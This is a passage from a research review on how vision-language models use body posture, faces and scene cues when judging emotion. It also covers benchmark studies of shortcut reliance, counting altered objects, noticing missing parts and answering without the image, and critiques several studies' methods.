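On questions about text in photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 70.1% without cropping, 76.0% with one crop and 79.8% with the three nested crops. Three crops that weren't nested gave 76.7%, so the wider views seem to matter more than the number of crops. Jung and colleagues didn't test emotion either, but their method suits posture better than a single crop does.

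### Moving attention away from sinks

Another approach changes the attention weights directly. Kang and colleagues take attention away from attention sinks, the tokens that receive high weights without contributing much, and give it to the other visual tokens. They do this only in heads that already concentrate on informative parts of the picture. In each of these heads, 60% of the attention on sinks goes into a budget Ω, and every other visual token receives a share:

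new weight = old weight + Ω × old weight / (sum of old weights on these visual tokens)

If one head gives half of its attention to sinks in the text and divides the rest as shown below, the budget is 60% of the remaining 50%, or 30 percentage points.

| Tokens | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sinks | 50% | 20% |
| Other text | 20% | 20% |
| Face | 18% | 36% |
| Body | 6% | 12% |
| Rest of the picture | 6% | 12% |

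In this attention head, the method doubles attention to both the body and the face. Because each token's share depends on its old weight, the face still gets three times as much attention as the body. The method makes a model attend more to the picture but doesn't correct its preference for some parts over others.

Face masking could change this. If the grey block acted as a sink, the method would take attention from it and give some to the body. Otherwise, the method would strengthen attention to the block. Kang and colleagues didn't test hidden faces, so nobody knows which would happen.

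On general tests, the method brought small but consistent gains. LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) rose from 62.0% to 63.5% on GQA, a set of questions about everyday images, and Qwen2-VL-7B (2024) from 64.5% to 64.7%. The gains were larger on MMVP, a test of visual understanding, where Qwen2-VL rose from 52.1% to 55.6% and InternVL2-8B (2024) from 51.3% to 56.7%.

### Supplying the posture separately

Popescu and colleagues found that telling Gemini to ignore the background helped only a little, so they built a separate classifier, BECKI, that receives the posture as numbers. Software locates 17 points on the body, such as the shoulders, elbows and knees, and records each point's position, depth and confidence score. BECKI combines these with a greyscale picture and two written descriptions from a vision-language model, one of the scene and one of any mismatch between the person's emotion and the background.

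The researchers trained BECKI on bodies with blurred faces from BEAST, placed on backgrounds that contradicted the emotion. They also tested it on EMOTIC photographs of people with visible faces and at least 15 visible body points. Both tests had four emotion labels, so guessing would give about 25% on BEAST. The table shows recall in percent, averaged so that common emotions count more.

| Input | BEAST, faces blurred | EMOTIC, faces visible |
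|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 18.0 | 69.6 |
| Descriptions and body points | 60.2 | 80.2 |
| Descriptions, body points and picture | 95.9 | 90.5 |

The body points added 42 percentage points when the face was blurred but only 11 when it was visible, as expected if they replaced missing facial information. The descriptions alone did worse than guessing on BEAST, probably because the backgrounds were chosen to mislead.

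The 95.9% is probably too high, though. Popescu and colleagues set aside 20% of the samples for validation but don't say whether they kept different versions of the same body together. They also report a peak accuracy of 96.31%, which isn't possible with 51 pictures, a fifth of the original 254, so the validation set probably contained several versions of some bodies on different backgrounds. If BECKI had been trained on other versions of those bodies, it could recognize the pictures without using the posture. Oddly, the published precision and F1 scores are also identical in all three BEAST rows, although recall differs.

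Even a reliable result would be weak evidence about whether vision-language models can use the body, because BECKI learned its four labels from examples and other software had already located the shoulders. The approach could still be practical for developers who need a system that works when faces are hidden.

### Training separate channels for face and action

Training can also build the separation into the model itself. *MASP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds six small modules to Qwen2-VL-7B (2024), one each for facial expression, human action, scene, objects, brightness and colourfulness. Each module learns to extract its kind of information from the image encoder's output by answering questions about it, without access to the rest of the visual information. The researchers then freeze the modules and train 32 artificial prompt tokens, which help the language model turn this information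 into an emotion label.

Accuracy on EmoSet, a large collection of emotional images, rose from 54.0% to 83.2%, and on the smaller Emotion6 from 51.7% to 74.8%. The original Qwen model had no training on these labels, so some of the gain probably comes from learning the task rather than from separating the cues. Adding the modules without the trained prompt tokens lowered accuracy, so a separate channel for what people are doing apparently isn't enough unless the model has learned to use it.

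The action module could still supply information when a face is hidden and the facial module can't. But these collections label the emotion an image evokes in the viewer, which can differ from what the person in it feels. A photograph of an angry man, for example, may well frighten people. Human action is also broader than posture. For example, "sitting on a bench" describes what a man is doing but leaves out his slumped shoulders.

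## Shortcuts and brittle visual reasoning beyond pictures of people

Vision-language models also rely too much on familiar cues in pictures of objects and scenes. They miss fire hydrants more often when the hydrants are away from streets, and models released in 2026 often report that part of an object is visible after someone has edited it out of the picture. Relying on faces fits this pattern only partly, because a facial expression is real evidence of a feeling, whereas a street is just where hydrants usually stand.

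### Misleading cues in everyday questions

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, searched for shortcuts by starting from a model's mistakes. They gave GPT-4o (2024) 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures, and it got 11,225 wrong. They narrowed these down in three steps:

1. GPT-4o judged whether a misleading cue had probably caused each error, and named the cue. This left 1,717 questions.
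2. People checked these judgements and kept 194.
3. An image generator made ten pictures with the cue and ten without it for each question, all with the same right answer. The researchers kept a question if at least one of three models did 30 or more percentage points better without the cue. This left 124, each with a different kind of cue.

In one example, someone holds an umbrella in visible sunlight, and the model has to name the weather. If a model answered "sunny" for nine of the ten pictures without an umbrella but only five of the ten with one, the gap would be 40 percentage points and the question would be kept.

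The umbrella is still evidence of rain. Suppose 30% of pictures show rain, and umbrellas appear in 60% of the rainy pictures and 5% of the dry ones. An umbrella alone then makes rain 84% likely. Suppose also that bright sunlight appears in 70% of the dry pictures but only 2% of the rainy ones. With both in view, the chance of rain drops to 13%, so a good observer can take the umbrella into account and still answer "sunny".

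The table shows percentage accuracy for some of the 15 models.

| Model | Original 124 questions | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B (2024) | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B (2025) | 37.9 | 42.4 | 77.6 |
| Qwen-VL-Max (2025) | 37.1 | 42.9 | 78.8 |
| o4-mini (2025) | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| Guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

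No model beat guessing on the original questions. Two open models scored slightly higher than the 37.1% that the paper's abstract gives as the best result, which is the score of the best closed model. These results are weaker evidence against the models than they seem, because Yang and colleagues chose questions that a strong model had already got wrong, and similar models tend to make similar mistakes. GPT-4o's score of 15.3% is low because of this selection.

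The generated pictures are a fairer test, but the ordinary questions differ from the ones asked about those pictures, so the gap between the last two columns doesn't measure the effect of the cue. Some of the 124 cues may also have passed the last step by luck. A model that had a 50% chance of getting each picture right, with or without the cue, would still show a 30-point gap about 13% of the time, and any of three models could produce such a gap on each question.

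Yang and colleagues further trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) on generated pictures for most of the cues, then tested it on original questions with cues it hadn't seen in training. Its accuracy on these questions rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. Llama-3.2-11B changed in much the same way.

Yang and colleagues infer that models may rely on shortcuts for their scores on ordinary questions. A simpler possibility is that the models learned to reject the most obvious option, because every training picture had a tempting wrong answer. That habit would help with any question of this type and hurt on others. Mixing ordinary questions into the training produced a compromise for Qwen, which scored 64.8% on the unseen cues and 74.5% on ordinary questions.

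All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do much better.

### Objects away from their usual surroundings

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) started from objects instead of mistakes. The researchers used GPT-4 to list up to 32 cues for each object, meaning things that often appear near it, such as a road near a fire hydrant. A detection program then ranked photographs by how clearly they showed each cue. The researchers asked a model whether it saw the object in the 50 or 100 photographs at each end of the ranking. For each object, they reported the cue that made the largest difference to the model's answers.

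Llama-3.2-11B recognized 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83% of those in unusual places, such as a warehouse. It also detected hydrants that weren't there seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures.

The table gives averages for COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, in percent. A later version of the paper added Qwen3.5-9B.

| Model | Object found, cue present | Object found, cue absent | False report, cue present | False report, cue absent |
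|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B (2026) | 96.9 | 86.4 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B (2024) | 95.3 | 80.1 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.2-11B (2024) | 95.0 | 80.0 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B (2024) | 95.6 | 79.6 | 21.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 88.0 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |

Hosseini and colleagues report that these cues increase false reports more than tenfold. The increase was about 10- to 26-fold on photographs from ImageNet, another large collection. On COCO, it was 5- to 8-fold for the four older models and 23-fold for Qwen3.5. The ratios are large partly because the starting rates were very low. For example, GPT-4o-mini's 26-fold increase on ImageNet was from 0.2% to 5.2%.

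These figures probably overstate the effect of a typical cue, since they come from the strongest of many candidates. The photographs with and without a cue also show different scenes, so a hydrant in a warehouse may be harder to see for reasons other than the missing cue.

The researchers also deleted the patches containing the object before the image encoder processed them. On COCO, three models still reported the object in 35% to 40% of pictures with the cue and about 15% of those without it. The deleted patches may have left a gap in the shape of the object, and the models could have identified the object from that shape.

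Telling a model about the cue didn't help much. In one test, Qwen2-VL found 98.1% of objects when the cue was present and 91.9% when it was absent. When the prompt named the strongest cue, the figures were 97.0% and 88.9%, a slightly larger gap. Simple classifiers trained on an image encoder's output showed a similar bias, so at least some of the bias arises before the language model.

### Removing a street and removing a face

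*SPELUNKA* (2026) describes spurious correlations as features that go with the right answer by coincidence or because of some third factor. Cities put hydrants beside streets, but the street isn't part of what makes something a hydrant. Once the hydrant is in plain view, the street adds nothing:

P(hydrant | clear view of it, street) = P(hydrant | clear view of it)

No such equation holds for a face. Even with a clear view of the man's slumped shoulders, his expression is still informative:

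P(sad | posture, expression) ≠ P(sad | posture)

A model should therefore give the street almost no weight when the hydrant is clearly visible, but give a visible face a good deal of weight. The possible fault with faces is that the model doesn't shift weight to other evidence when the face is hidden or misleading.

When the street is missing from a photograph of a hydrant, the hydrant is still visible, so any drop in accuracy that doesn't come from harder photographs is a fault in the model. Covering a face, by contrast, removes evidence, so a drop is a fault only if it is larger than a perfect observer's would be.

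A picture of a street without a hydrant is more like a picture of an unhappy man smiling, because each shows a familiar cue without the thing it usually indicates. But judging the man's mood requires the model to weigh the smile against another real cue, while the street only requires it to check whether a hydrant is there.

Many shortcuts use cues that are relevant but unreliable. An umbrella is evidence of rain, and the direction of a man's head is evidence of where he is looking, though his eyes are better evidence. A street can help identify a hydrant that is only a red blur in the distance. Yang and colleagues say they focused on correlations that are "not necessarily irrelevant" but not reliable in general. In their largest category, 37% of the cues, the model relied on the most prominent thing in the picture. For example, it overlooked someone sitting in a corner because another person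 was jumping in the middle. This category is probably the closest to face reliance.

### Familiar objects with extra or missing parts

In May 2025, *Vision Language Models are Biased* reported that five leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, correctly answered every question about pictures of ordinary animals, logos, flags and game boards. Their average accuracy fell to 17% on altered pictures, such as a dog with an extra leg. Removing the background raised it to 38%.

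That result is now out of date. In *Seed 2.0 Official Launch*, the Chinese developer ByteDance Seed says its 2026 model is among the leaders on this test. The scores it published for several models range from 21.4% to 77.4%. The test has been public since 2025, so some of the improvement may come from training on similar pictures.

Recent models still count much less accurately when a picture shows something unusual. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) uses 554 pairs of pictures, each with a normal version and one with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. Sixteen models from 2025 and 2026 averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In about 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number, so most of these errors were not random miscounts.

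Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) scored highest on the normal pictures (96.9%) but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. Reasoning was off in these tests, and turning it on for four of the models raised their accuracy by an average of 3.8 points.

Models were also worse at noticing missing parts than extra ones. They gave the usual number 64% to 67% of the time after a removal, and 22% to 36% of the time after an addition. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) used 452 real photographs, each edited to remove one essential part, such as the spout of a kettle. In October 2026, they asked nine models whether the part was visible.

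| Model (all 2026) | Noticed the missing part |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70% |
| Qwen3.8 Omni Flash | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 54% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 47% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 46% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 45% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 43% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 40% |
| People | 98% |

The models answered correctly for 94% to 100% of the unedited photographs. The human score is slightly inflated, because the same three people's answers determined which pictures the researchers edited again. When Luo and colleagues showed the models their first answers and a report that a detector hadn't found the part, the models still repeated 44% to 85% of their errors.

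This is the closest object test to hiding a face, but it differs in two important ways. The edited picture looks normal, whereas a grey block makes it obvious that something is hidden. The errors also differ, because the models in the object test filled in what is usually there. If the models that Saim and colleagues tested had filled in a typical face, we might expect more "Happiness" answers, since that is the most common expression in everyday photographs, but they answered "Neutral" more often.

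Brittleness also varies by subject. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 (2025) fell from 93.2% on ordinary counting pictures to 15.1% on altered ones, but its score on industrial pictures rose from 72.6% to 85.1%. We can therefore infer little about how a model will handle a covered face from its weakness on altered animals.

### Information that models have but don't use

A model may give the usual answer because its visual tokens don't encode the unusual detail, or because they do and the model doesn't use it. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these explanations apart by asking models about the colour, material or shape of an object. They trained simple classifiers to detect the right answer in a model's visual tokens. They estimated that the tokens contained the necessary information in 84% of the errors by LLaVA-1.6-7B (2024)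 and 70% of those by Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025), with conservative lower bounds of 78% and 61%.

In a check, increasing the models' attention to the object corrected errors twice as often when the classifiers had detected the information as when they hadn't.

Alzahrani and colleagues found something similar but weaker for counting. Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) directed 35% more attention to the counted parts when it was right than when it was wrong. Yet increasing attention to those parts raised accuracy by only 3.3 points on average across 14 models, even with the best of 12 settings for each model, so attention seems to explain only a small part of the problem.

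### Answering without the picture

Some models can do well on picture questions without seeing the picture. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six widely used tests. Four models from 2025 (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two versions of Gemini Pro) kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Guessing explains some of this, since a model that normally scores 80% on a four-option test would keep about 31% of its accuracy by answering at random.

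*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that, for 46% of its questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. This measure is lenient because one model's lucky guess is enough to count. The benefit of having the image ranged from 1 to 77 percentage points across ten subjects. The paper argues that training does little to discourage models from ignoring the image, because they can still predict most answers well without it and the training data never include a missing or mismatched image.

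This kind of shortcut matters less for emotion tests, because the question "What does this person feel?" contains no clue to the answer. But a blank picture would be an easy control for the masking experiments. If a model outputs "Neutral" as often for a blank picture as for masked photographs, that answer is probably its default rather than a response to posture.

### What carries over to faces

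The best-supported parallel is that models sometimes fail to use evidence they have. Llama-3.2-11B and Gemma-3-12B did this on BESST, where a better prompt raised their scores on the same faceless bodies. But the estimates of 70% and 84% don't apply to reading body language, because a car's colour is much easier to detect than the meaning of a posture, and in the mime test most errors began with a wrong description of the movement.

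The success of further training probably extends to faces, in principle. A model trained on varied photographs with hidden or misleading faces might learn to use the body as evidence in new ones. The downside could be greater than for the umbrella, though, because faces are usually reliable evidence. If every face in the training pictures were misleading, the model would learn to discount that evidence, so developers would need to include plenty of ordinary photographs.

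Naming the misleading cue in the prompt did little to improve object recognition, whereas the structured prompt recovered a large part of what the models lost when faces were covered. The hydrant results suggest that some of that recovery may have come from the scene.
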